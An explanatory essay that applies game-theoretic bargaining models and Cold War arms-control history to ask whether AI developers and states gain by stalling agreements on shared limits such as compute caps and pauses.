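# Whether AI developers and states can gain by stalling agreements on shared AI limits

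## What it means to stall an agreement on AI limits

An agreement on AI limits commits two or more developers of artificial intelligence to the same restriction on how far or how fast they advance their systems. Advocates argue that the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, may soon improve faster than people can learn to control them, and that no developer can easily slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made both points in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to be the one that slows down. A party that accepts both points may still stall, which means deliberately delaying or blocking an agreement because it expects to gain from the delay. Whether it gains depends largely on what it loses in each month without a limit and on how its rivals respond.

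### Parties and limits

A principal here is a party that can accept or refuse a limit on its own AI development. Principals can be companies, such as the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or states, above all the United States and China. Two principals rarely have equally capable AI, so the one ahead is called the leader and the one behind is called the follower. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

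A shared limit is a restriction that several parties accept together. The simplest to write down is a cap on training compute, the computing power a developer uses to train a model. Finke points out that progress continues under a cap, because better data and algorithms still raise what a model can do with the same computing power. The parties can also raise the cap in steps. A pause goes further and stops progress for a time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines one such proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

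An agreed slower pace falls between a cap and a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His follow-up in November suggested, among other rules, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

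A compute cap most restricts the developer or state with the most chips, while a pause preserves the leader's advantage, at least at first. Two parties that both want a limit can therefore still disagree about which one to adopt.

### Choosing the terms and keeping to them

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), separates two problems that almost every international agreement has to overcome. A bargaining problem exists when several workable deals would each leave all the parties better off than no deal, but the parties rank those deals differently. An enforcement problem exists when a party can gain for a while by breaking the agreement after signing it. Dividing a fixed amount of permitted training compute between the United States and China is a bargaining problem, while making sure that neither runs a hidden data centre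 is an enforcement problem.

The standard model of enforcement is the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on strategic dilemmas, includes a version in which two states choose between a verifiable limit on lethal autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. If both hold back, they stay at rough parity. Each does best if it alone accelerates and worst if it alone holds back. The table below applies the same structure to two principals under a compute cap. The payoffs are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of Fearon's model. They represent value per year, with principal A's payoff listed first.

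| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 0.5, 0.5 | −11, 10 |
| A breaks the cap | 10, −11 | −1, −1 |

Suppose the two play once. If B keeps the cap, A gets 10 by breaking it and only 0.5 by keeping it. If B breaks the cap, A loses 1 by breaking it too and 11 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the cap in either case, and so does B, so both end at −1, although each would have gotten 0.5 if both had kept it. Mutual racing is the equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

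When parties deal with each other repeatedly, the gain from breaching an agreement changes, because a party that breaches today can lose the other side's cooperation later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an early experiment in which Flood and Dresher had people play a repeated version of the game, and the players did not simply defect throughout. How much a party values future cooperation depends on its discount rate, which measures how much less it values a payoff for arriving one period later. At 10 percent a year, a benefit of 100 next year is worth about 90 now. An AI company that may run out of money before its next model ships has a high discount rate, while a government that expects to face the same rival for decades has a low one and is considered patient.

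Fearon worked out when a deal survives under a harsh rule, by which one detected breach ends cooperation for good. Write r for the discount rate. A party that keeps a deal worth z a year collects z/r in all. A party that cheats collects a larger amount, a, each year until the other side notices and reacts, which takes a time Δ; from then on it loses c a year. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

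r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

With the numbers in the table and a discount rate of 10 percent, the cap holds if each side can detect and answer a breach within about 17 months. At 30 percent, the limit is just under six months. Lopsided deals are more fragile. At the 10 percent rate, a principal that receives 0.3 a year from the cap instead of 0.5 complies only if detection and response take no more than about 15 months.

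Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can race, slow down or stop at any moment. They find that over a middle range of disaster risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Fearon's formula also depends on the victim of a breach still being able to retaliate. With AI, victims may not have that ability for long, so Gan concentrates on the response window, the time a party has to act between a rival's secret breach of a limit and the point when the breach becomes decisive.

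The remaining term, c, is the cost of no agreement, or what a party loses in each period while no limit is in force. Part of it is money, such as the price of training runs that a company would skip under a limit. Much of the rest is danger, which these models express as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, amounts to a probability of about 11 percent. If a pause would remove that hazard, a year of haggling over the pause exposes each side to that 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A hazard that continues whatever the parties sign acts instead like extra impatience, because it makes every future payoff less likely to arrive, including the gains from a better bargain.

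### What counts as a stall

Let S be the value to a principal of signing the best deal now on offer, N the value of never having a limit, and W the value it expects from refusing that deal. The principal stalls when it deliberately refuses or delays the deal and W > S > N. This means it prefers the deal to never having a limit, but expects to do even better by refusing.

In an example based on the table, a discount rate of 10 percent gives a deal worth 0.5 a year a present value of 5, and racing forever a value of −10. Suppose A believes that one more year of racing will get B to accept terms worth 0.7 a year. Refusing is then worth about 5.4, so A stalls. If B takes two years to give way, refusing is worth only about 3.9, and A should have signed. A gains by refusing only if B gives way within roughly 15 months. If B takes longer, A's refusal still counts as stalling, because A expected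 it to bring better terms.

A principal can expect to gain from stalling in three ways. One is to hold out in the expectation that its rival will concede first, as A does here. Economists model that contest as a war of attrition.

A principal may instead delay because it expects to have a stronger negotiating position later. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre, and about four months as the quickest build to date. A follower with such a site half finished has a reason to let the talks run until the site opens, because it would then get a larger share of compute if the agreement divided it by installed capacity.

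A staller can also gain from other parties' restraint without receiving any concession. In Finke's scenario, the NATO members and China sign a compute cap while some less capable states stay outside. Those states benefit from whatever safety the cap provides and remain free to acquire chips. Such free-riders may never intend to sign, but their refusal still fits the definition of stalling because they prefer everyone accepting the limit to nobody accepting it.

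A party can have more than one motive for stalling. A follower waiting for its data centre may also hope that the leader will lose patience and improve the offer. The motives call for different responses, though. A concession ends a hold-out for better terms but does little about a party that is waiting to grow, and neither a concession nor more time moves a party that is content to stay outside the agreement.

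### Other reasons for delay

Many agreements fail or drag on without anyone stalling. In a deadlock, at least one party prefers no agreement to every agreement on offer, so N exceeds S and there is nothing to hold out for. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. Abiri thinks this belief is false, partly because leads in AI vanish so fast. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A government that sincerely holds the belief is nevertheless in deadlock, even if it is mistaken.

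A party that fears cheating is in a different position, because it would want the deal if it could trust the other side to comply. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Inspection can also frighten the party being inspected. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections because it expected the United States to use them for spying. Fearon quotes Nikita Khrushchev, who answered American assurances on this point by saying that nobody can stop a mouse from going for the cheese.

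The parties may also sincerely disagree about the danger. Gan runs his model with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development and again with a 25 percent chance. Two governments with those two views would value the same pause very differently, and the less worried one would ask for more in return, even with no tactical motive.

Negotiations can also be slow because the work is difficult. Fearon lists complexity among the causes of delay in the Law of the Sea and world trade negotiations. A compute cap raises its own difficult questions, such as when to lift it. Finke finds that a condition tied to the actual level of risk tends to be hard to verify, while a simple expiry date is easy to verify but may arrive before the risk has fallen. Even modest arrangements take time. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) notes that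 an emergency channel for AI incidents, which American and Chinese officials discussed in September, was still not operating in mid-November.

The need for domestic approval also adds delay. A leader who has assembled a coalition behind one offer may find it very hard to assemble another, so an unchanged position can reflect domestic politics more than resolve in the negotiations. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes two obstacles in the United States, a Congress that legislates in small steps and a president who bristles at anything that could hinder the industry.

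In all of these cases, outsiders see only that a party has not signed. The party's own explanation is of limited help, because admitting to holding out would give its rival a reason to wait, and a party in deadlock rarely wants the blame for refusing. Either can claim instead that verification is not good enough.

American policy in the 1950s shows how much interpretations of a stalled agreement can differ. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that arms control was unenforceable without on-site inspection, which suggests that they feared cheating. Matthew Evangelista, whose study Fearon discusses, concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with Moscow, which would make it a case of deadlock. Fearon thinks a hold-out fits better, citing a June 1955 memo in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued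 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree, so anyone judging live negotiations over AI should expect to know less about the parties' motives.

The same problem affects how people interpret proposals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists interpretations of Amodei's September essay, starting with the view that it was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share offering. It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which saw the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

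### Four tests and how they mislead

A party's conduct is better evidence of why it is stalling than its explanations are. A party in deadlock will reject any terms on offer, whereas one that is holding out will agree if the terms improve enough. Varying the kind of improvement can show what the obstacle is, since a party that fears cheating will respond to better monitoring but not to a larger share of compute. The test ban talks of the early Cold War come close to a clean trial of this method. The United States and the Soviet Union had bargained for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number and conduct of on-site inspections. In 1963 they turned to a limited ban that needed no inspectors, and signed it. Inspection had evidently been a real obstacle to some agreement, though not necessarily the only obstacle to a wider one. The method misleads when a party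 rejects a good offer to look tough and draw out a better one, because while it does so an observer cannot tell holding out from deadlock. A government that cannot get any offer through its legislature will also fail to move when the terms improve.

A standstill is a temporary freeze on the disputed activity while talks continue. Refusing one counts against a principal that claims to need only time, because a freeze does little harm to a principal whose lawyers are still drafting or whose parliament is slow, but removes the reason for delay if it is stalling to grow stronger. Honest principals may still object, since a standstill is seldom neutral. A follower may object because the freeze keeps it in second place. A leader may object as well, at least to a long freeze. In Gan's illustrative scenario, computing power keeps accumulating during a pause, so the time a follower would need to catch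 up by breaking the pause falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Accepting a standstill doesn't prove good faith either, because a leader that is happy with its lead may welcome the freeze and then stall over everything else.

A party that doubles its training capacity during the talks is changing the balance on which any deal will rest, whatever its negotiators promise. But this doesn't prove that it is stalling. A party that expects the talks to fail will build as insurance, and fear that a rival is secretly racing is reason enough to build. It is also hard to infer a party's intentions from its data centers, since the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or support safety research. Restraint is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic delayed pretraining for its next flagship model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, from November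 2026 to January, and moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related tasks. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, by Amodei's own account in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A rival could treat the delay as evidence for or against stalling. Fudenberg and Koh add that a firm's internal progress may stay hidden until deployment, and in their model this lag makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

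The last test is what happens when the other side meets a demand. If a new demand promptly replaces it, the old one was probably a pretext. By the time of the first strategic arms limitation agreement in 1972, satellites let both superpowers check compliance without inspectors on the ground. Some in the American military still objected that monitoring was inadequate, and Fearon judges that the objection was often cover for disliking the terms. With AI, however, honest demands will change as well. Finke expects governments to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other fields, and a safeguard that satisfied a principal may seem inadequate months later, after the next generation of models. A careful staller can also avoid changing its demand by choosing one that nobody can meet, such as certainty that no hidden training run exists anywhere in the world.

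None of the four tests settles on its own whether a party is stalling, and failing just one proves very little. The evidence is probably strongest when a party refuses even a short, verifiable standstill, builds quickly, and replaces each demand with a new one as the other side meets it.

### Talks without a deal to enforce

All four tests assume that the parties could enforce an agreement. In Fearon's model, if both sides expect any deal to collapse into mutual cheating, its terms stop mattering. A party may as well hold out forever, or concede everything at once with no intention of complying. In such cases Fearon expects discussions about how to make monitoring and enforcement feasible, vague commitments that serve other political purposes, or no bargaining at all. American conduct in the 1950s fits the second of these. Dulles cared more about winning public opinion through the arms talks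 than about reaching an agreement, and he backed the 1955 "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection largely to divert pressure for arms control.

Talks without serious bargaining are weak evidence of stalling, because stalling means passing up a deal worth having, and in such talks no such deal exists yet. Serious bargaining suggests that the parties expect an agreement to have an effect, since they would have little reason to fight over the details of a text that everyone will ignore.

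AI limits may well be unenforceable for now. In Finke's more pessimistic scenario, no signatory can shut down another's data centres, so reputation is the main reason to comply. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a common pace, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Fearon predicts this kind of discussion when monitoring is not yet feasible. A principal that expects to gain from delay can also stall at this stage, by obstructing the work on verification and then rejecting every limit on the true ground that it cannot be verified.

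As of early December 2026, no shared limit binds the leading American developers. The accord their chief executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and VandeHei and Allen count no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but that understanding does not limit AI development, and neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

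## Holding out for better terms

Once two principals believe they could enforce a limit, they have reason to fight over its terms, because whatever they sign may bind them for years. Fearon models this fight as a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides until one gives in and the other gets the terms it wants. His model predicts how long the contest should last. With one added mathematical term, it also covers a case he did not consider, in which a catastrophe may strike before the parties agree.

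### The basic contest

Two states have found two workable agreements, x and y, and cannot easily draft a third. Each agreement is a number between 0 and 1, which in an AI version might be state 1's share of all permitted training compute. Each year, state 1 would get x from the first agreement or y from the second, and state 2 would get 1 − x or 1 − y. Because x is larger than y, state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y. Until one of them accepts the other's preferred agreement, state 1 loses c1 a year and state 2 loses c2. Both discount the future at rate r, and either agreement would hold once signed.

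Consider state 1 as it decides whether to hold out a little longer. If state 2 concedes in the meantime, state 1 gets x instead of y in every later year, and that improvement is worth (x − y)/r today. If state 2 stands firm, state 1 has gone without y and has also paid c1, so waiting costs it y + c1 a year. Write h2 for the rate at which state 2 concedes, meaning the chance per year that it gives in, given that it has not done so yet. State 1 is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the gain equals the cost:

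h2 × (x − y)/r = y + c1

Solving for h2, and repeating the argument from state 2's side, gives the two rates:

h2 = r(y + c1)/(x − y)

h1 = r(1 − x + c2)/(x − y)

The indifference is necessary because neither side can afford a predictable breaking point. If state 1 knew that state 2 would give in on 1 March, it would never concede in February, and state 2 would then do better to concede at once and save itself the costs. In any equilibrium with a chance of delay, each side therefore keeps the other guessing, and the two rates stay constant over time. A concession by either side ends the standoff, so the mean delay is one divided by the sum of the rates:

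mean delay = (x − y)/(r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 1 a year (x = 1), the worse deal is worth 0 (y = 0), each side loses 5 a year without an agreement, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Compared with no agreement, a side gains 5 a year from the worse deal and 6 from the better one, so winning is 20 percent better than losing. Each side concedes at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the mean delay is one year. The parties agree within a year about 63 percent of the time, and about one standoff in twenty lasts more than three years.

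On average, neither side gains by holding out in this equilibrium. Each is indifferent between waiting and conceding immediately, because the expected losses from delay cancel the expected gain from better terms. The game also has more efficient equilibria, in which one side concedes at the start with some probability. The other side then gains, because its rival expected it to be stubborn before the contest began. The losses from delay and the discount rate do not determine which side has that advantage.

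The formulas also imply that the state hurt more by delay wins more often. If state 1's cost of delay rises from 5 to 8, state 2 has to concede faster to keep state 1 willing to wait, so state 1 wins 62 percent of the time. Real negotiations are unlikely to work this way. The result depends on each side knowing the other's cost exactly, and it disappears when costs are private.

### How patience lengthens a standoff

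The mean delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate. In the example, the average standoff lasts two years if the rate falls from 10 percent to 5, and five years if it falls to 2 percent. A patient state has more reason to hold out because it gives more weight to the better deal's distant benefits and loses less by conceding next year instead of this year.

Patience helps parties enforce an agreement, but it also often lets them hold out longer for better terms. Raising the discount rate from 10 to 30 percent makes the parties less patient. This cuts the mean delay from a year to four months, but leaves far less time to catch a breach of the compute cap described earlier.

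States also have little reason to stall over an agreement they expect to be short-lived, because delay uses up the time they have to collect its benefits. Central banks usually agree quickly on joint interventions in currency markets, while Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades. Fearon offers such comparisons only as rough support, since he has no good measure of how much governments discount the future. The comparisons suggest that a one-year cap on training compute would be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, though the advantage shrinks if both sides expect the first division of compute to set the precedent for every renewal.

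*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of nuclear diplomacy, seems to contradict this. It examines three attempts at cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s, of which one succeeded, one failed and one worked for a time. McDonnell concludes that cooperation is more likely to develop and last when policy-makers have long time horizons, meaning that they are willing to give up easy short-term benefits, such as a chance to publicly blame the other side for a breakdown. But he also finds cooperation more likely where neither side expects to gain on the other. In the war of attrition, x and y are then close together, so patience adds almost no incentive to hold out. Both claims could be true if patience helps when the possible deals are nearly even and hurts when they are lopsided, but three cases are too few to establish this.

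Laboratory evidence shows that a longer future can prevent agreement, although it comes from a different game. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley reports an experiment he ran in 2009 with 72 students, 36 in each of two conditions. Player A offered player B a share of a resource worth 1. If B refused, each player lost 0.2, and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for as long as the game continued. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent from the second period on, so B had a reason to refuse early. The chance that play would continue after each period was 30 percent in one condition and 70 percent in the other. In theory, B should refuse every first offer when the chance of continuing is 70 percent and accept a suitable one when it is 30 percent.

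Each group played the whole series of matches twice. The second time, B refused 63 percent of first-period offers in the long-future condition and 51 percent in the short one. When the offer was at least 0.7, B refused 61 and 35 percent. The first time, overall refusals hardly differed between the conditions, which Tingley attributes to inexperience. Even experienced players refused far more often in the short condition than the theory predicts. The game also depends on a known shift in the players' relative strength, which is a separate motive for refusing a deal, so the experiment does not directly test the war of attrition.

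### Private costs and the incentive to seem unhurried

Governments rarely know how much a delay hurts the other side. In Fearon's second version of the model, each state knows its own cost of no agreement but knows only that the other's lies between 1 and 2 a year, with every value equally likely. The winner gets a deal worth 1 a year, and the loser gets one worth 0. In equilibrium, a state with cost c holds out for this many years:

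t(c) = (1/r) × ln[c / (2(c − 1))]

At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state with a cost of 1.8 gives in after about 14 months, one with a cost of 1.5 after four years, and one with a cost of 1.2 after eleven, so the side that suffers less from delay wins. Holding out is also evidence that a state's costs are low, because a state with high costs could claim the same but would not find it worthwhile to wait that long.

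The standoff ends when the first of the two states gives in, which takes (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about three years at a discount rate r of 10 percent. Fearon's article gives (ln 8 − 1)/r, or nearly eleven years, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given in. The error does not affect his conclusion, since both expressions grow without limit as the discount rate approaches zero.

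Both sides therefore have a reason to hide how badly they need a deal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* records a similar worry that President Eisenhower raised in May 1955, during a progress report on disarmament policy. He feared that if the Russians learned the substance of the American plans, they would base their own minimum positions on it and then press for concessions he could not envisage. AI developers whose leaders describe an unrestrained race as extremely dangerous have already partly revealed how badly they need a deal.

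A state might also hold out because it fears that one concession will bring a larger demand. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, examined this fear with a model in which one country makes an offer and the other either accepts or fights. The first country can withdraw an accepted offer and ask for more, but in equilibrium it never does. If it makes a tough offer, it has already set the terms at the limit of what a weak opponent would accept, so learning that the opponent is weak gives it no reason to ask for more. The argument assumes that only beliefs have changed, so it does not rule out new demands from a rival that has grown stronger since the deal.

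Private information can also end talks. In many models of international crises, a country that receives too small an offer goes to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, let that country make a counteroffer or attack at any point. If it is reasonably patient, in some equilibria it makes a counteroffer that the other side accepts. If it is very impatient, a low first offer always leads to war. They suggest that a leader who expects to lose office soon would behave this way. Patience thus prolongs a standoff over terms but also makes a party less likely to abandon the talks.

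### Adding a catastrophe

Fearon's states pay a steady price for delay, and no single event can ruin them. To represent AI, suppose that a catastrophe has a hazard of λ a year for as long as no limit is in force. It would strike both sides, end all future benefits and cost each of them a further lump sum, L. An agreement removes the hazard. This extension does not appear in Fearon's article, but it follows from the same indifference condition. By waiting, state 1 now also risks the value of the worse deal, y/r, and the loss L:

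h2 × (x − y)/r = (y + c1) + λ(y/r + L)

State 2's rate of concession becomes:

h2 = [r(y + c1) + λ(y + rL)]/(x − y)

State 1's rate changes in the same way, with 1 − x in place of y and c2 in place of c1.

If Fearon's example includes a catastrophe with a hazard of 5 percent a year and a loss of 100, the expected loss from the hazard is 5 a year. This equals the existing yearly loss from having no agreement, so each side's rate of conceding doubles from 0.5 to 1 a year. The mean length of the standoff falls from a year to just under six months. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the agreement is about 2.4 percent, compared with 4.8 percent if both sides had ignored the danger and conceded at their old rates.

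A danger that both sides recognize therefore speeds up agreement roughly in proportion to its size. Raising the hazard tenfold, to 50 percent a year, increases the chance of catastrophe during the standoff only to about 4.3 percent. But even at the lower hazard, two rational parties accept a 2.4 percent chance of losing 100 each in a contest over a prize worth 10, and on average they end up no better off than if they had conceded at the start.

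Under the same formula, a freeze on AI development during the talks can prolong them, because it removes the hazard and perhaps some of the other costs, and with them much of the pressure to concede. If the hazard disappears and each side's remaining cost falls from 5 to 1, the mean delay grows to five years. Those years are safer than six months of racing if the freeze holds. The history of nuclear testing loosely fits this pattern. According to McDonnell, a moratorium on tests held for nearly three years while talks on a permanent ban struggled with verification, domestic pressure and the contest for world opinion. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, and the limited ban followed in 1963. But McDonnell does not attribute the slow progress to a lack of urgency, and one case cannot show that it was the cause.

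The two states may disagree about λ. If each knows the other's estimate, the odd property of the basic model returns, and the more worried state does better. If state 1 estimates λ at 5 percent and state 2 at zero, state 2 concedes at a rate of 1 a year and state 1 at a rate of 0.5, so state 1 gets its preferred deal in two-thirds of the agreements.

This result reverses when each side's estimate of the hazard is private. Suppose each side has an ordinary cost of 1 a year, would lose 100 if the hazard occurred, and puts the hazard somewhere between 0 and 1 percent a year. Each side's total expected cost is then between 1 and 2 a year, and Fearon's private-cost formula applies unchanged. A state that puts the hazard at 0.8 percent plans to concede after about 14 months, while one that puts it at 0.1 percent plans to hold out for 17 years.

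The less worried side tends to get the better terms, whether or not it is right about the danger, so a government that privately shares its rival's fears has a reason to sound calm. The more worried side benefits from any evidence that makes the other side more worried, and it may gain more by funding joint research on the hazard than by improving its offer. This reasoning assumes that neither side treats the other's confidence as evidence about the danger. If they did, a long refusal to concede could persuade the more worried side that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

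### Compromise offers and rigid demands

The model allows only two deals, but the parties can divide a compute cap in any proportion. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed two bargainers who take turns proposing how to split a prize. Suppose that a payoff one round later is worth a fraction d of the same payoff now. If the proposer in each round keeps a share s, the other side can refuse, make the next proposal and get s, which is worth d × s today. The proposer therefore offers d × s, so 1 − s = d × s and s = 1/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 percent, and the other side accepts immediately. Since both can work out the result in advance, neither can gain by delaying, however patient they are.

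Bargainers agree immediately only if each side knows the other's preferences and responds promptly. Motty Perry and Philip Reny showed that delay can still occur if bargainers, as governments do, choose when to make offers and need time to react. Because new offers are also very difficult for governments domestically, Fearon treats the two-deal model as a fair approximation of many negotiations.

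When bargainers have private information, the theory makes no single prediction. The Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that bargainers settle almost at once as they lose less by waiting, which is the opposite of the result in the war of attrition. For example, if a seller can cut the price tomorrow, buyers expect the cut and refuse to pay more today, so the price falls immediately. Fearon notes that the conjecture holds under restrictive conditions, in which one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them. Two governments that exchange proposals while hiding facts about their own AI programs do not meet the first two conditions. When both sides can make offers, delay in some equilibria grows without limit as the parties become more patient.

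Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied bargainers who are unsure of each other's strategies and might, for example, face an opponent who will never change its demand. A flexible negotiator then has a reason to pretend to be stubborn, and the first to stop pretending loses most of the prize. Abreu and Gul found that almost any bargaining procedure becomes a war of attrition as the time between offers shrinks, even though the parties could split the prize however they liked. The attrition model also tends to fit data on labor strikes better than models with a continuous stream of offers, which gives it some further support. An easily divided compute cap therefore does not guarantee a quick deal if the parties care about looking firm.

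Some negotiators deliberately make it hard for themselves to lower their demands. A leader can publicly promise never to accept less than a certain share, so that retreating would do serious political damage. Leventoğlu and Tarar point out that such tactics can leave a leader preferring conflict to backing down. A hostile legislature can serve the same purpose without any promise. During the test ban talks, American senators demanded on-site monitoring for a comprehensive ban, so American negotiators could credibly say that they were unable to drop the demand, but the Soviet Union still refused.

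In Fearon's example without the hazard, the better deal has a present value of 10, the worse deal 0 and permanent failure −50. A state that binds itself irrevocably gets 10 if its rival is still free to concede and −50 if the rival has bound itself too. It gains on average only if the chance that the rival has bound itself is below one in six. With the 5 percent hazard added, permanent failure is worth about −67, and the threshold falls to roughly 13 percent. Binding oneself first is therefore attractive if the rival is sure to notice in time, but it is reckless if both states may be doing it at once.

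AI agents that bargain for themselves or their principals could make binding commitments more common. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that can prove to each other what rule they will follow in a dispute, for instance over compute. Such an agent could commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and to insisting on at least half otherwise. If one agent locks in a demand for 50 percent and the other for 70 percent, the talks fail and each falls back on its best alternative to a deal, which may mean conflict. An agent may also block itself from learning of the other's commitments, to show that an early commitment cannot influence it. If both do this, neither learns in time that their demands are incompatible.

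### The arms talks of the 1950s and SALT I

The war of attrition model, in which each side wants an agreement but holds out for better terms, is hard to apply to American conduct in the disarmament talks of the 1950s, because officials in Washington may not have wanted any agreement. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, finds that the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955. He concludes from declassified American documents that the talks were a case of deadlock, in which at least one side prefers no agreement.

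Several State Department records support him. The *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense*, from June 1954, repeats the military leaders' view that it was "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with the Soviet Union that would not seriously harm American security. In the *Memorandum of a Conversation* from December 1955, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, told Secretary of State Dulles that his group had come to oppose any substantial disarmament. Dulles replied that if this was the American position, they would have to think hard about how to present it in public. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that he had the same concern that July, just after the American delegation had kept a proposed ban on the bomb out of the directive agreed at the Geneva summit. Dulles said there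 was now time to prepare public opinion, so that nobody could use American opposition to the ban as proof that the United States opposed disarmament.

Fearon's case for a hold-out rests mainly on Dulles's June 1955 memorandum about the limits of the Soviet economy. The State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* lists a draft that Dulles circulated on 29 June, the day before the National Security Council took up the subject. Fearon thinks Eisenhower and Dulles saw the arms race as costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. In his view, they were bargaining over the Cold War as a whole, and the disarmament talks were only one part of it.

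Holding out and deadlock would each explain why Washington refused a deal in 1955. A government that was holding out would have looked for terms if it had come to expect the Soviet economy to keep pace, while one in deadlock would have kept refusing. Washington's expectations did not change in this way, so its refusal alone does not show which account is correct.

Other details suggest a mixture of the two. Eisenhower's fear of leaks makes more sense if he had a minimum position to protect. Stassen's group would have welcomed an agreement that stabilized forces at about their present level, but it objected to deeper cuts because the Soviet Union could reverse them faster. The Joint Chiefs' position looks much closer to true deadlock. Evangelista himself stresses the links between coalitions inside a government and its bargaining abroad. Fearon accepts that the Joint Chiefs influenced Eisenhower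 and that their testimony before Congress could sometimes act as a veto. If Eisenhower could not have overruled them, the refusal would have happened even if he had been unwilling to wait.

For a long time, the refusal did poorly as a way to get better terms. When the superpowers signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement (SALT I) in 1972, the Soviet nuclear force was roughly equal to the American one, whereas a freeze in 1955 would have preserved a large American lead. The Soviet economy did eventually fail under the strain of competition, as a defender of Dulles could point out, but that took more than thirty years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a gain thirty years away is worth about 5 percent as much as the same gain today. Both countries also lived with the danger of nuclear war in the meantime.

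SALT I is a clearer example of bargaining over terms. Satellites could check compliance, so the main obstacle was who would back down. The two sides argued over how many antiballistic missile systems each could have and where to put them, and even more over which offensive missiles to count and what relative levels to allow. Fearon regards this as the pattern his model predicts when monitoring is adequate and both governments expect to deal with each other for a long time. Better verification of AI limits could have the same result. It would remove one obstacle to a compute cap, but it would also give both sides a reason to fight harder over how much compute each may use, because the terms would matter.

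### Which deadlines end a standoff

In the long rounds of trade negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the deadlines that negotiators set for themselves had little effect. The deadline that worked in the Kennedy Round came from Congress, which had given the American government authority to negotiate for a limited period. The decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before that authority was due to expire. John W. Evans, whose history of the round Fearon uses, argues that the Americans had reason to wait until they were certain that nobody would offer more. Other governments expected the United States to give ground because it could not accept a failure. The administration's decision not to ask Congress for an extension was probably the best evidence that they were wrong.

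The same kind of deadline failed two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round. The United States and the European Community each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. American negotiating authority ran out in December 1990, just after the farm talks collapsed in Brussels. The Bush administration obtained an extension to June 1993, but that date also passed without an agreement. Fearon suggests that the 1990 deadline was less credible than the 1967 one because the law already provided for a two-year extension unless Congress objected. The contrast suggests that a deadline ends a standoff when neither side expects an extension and both would lose by missing it.

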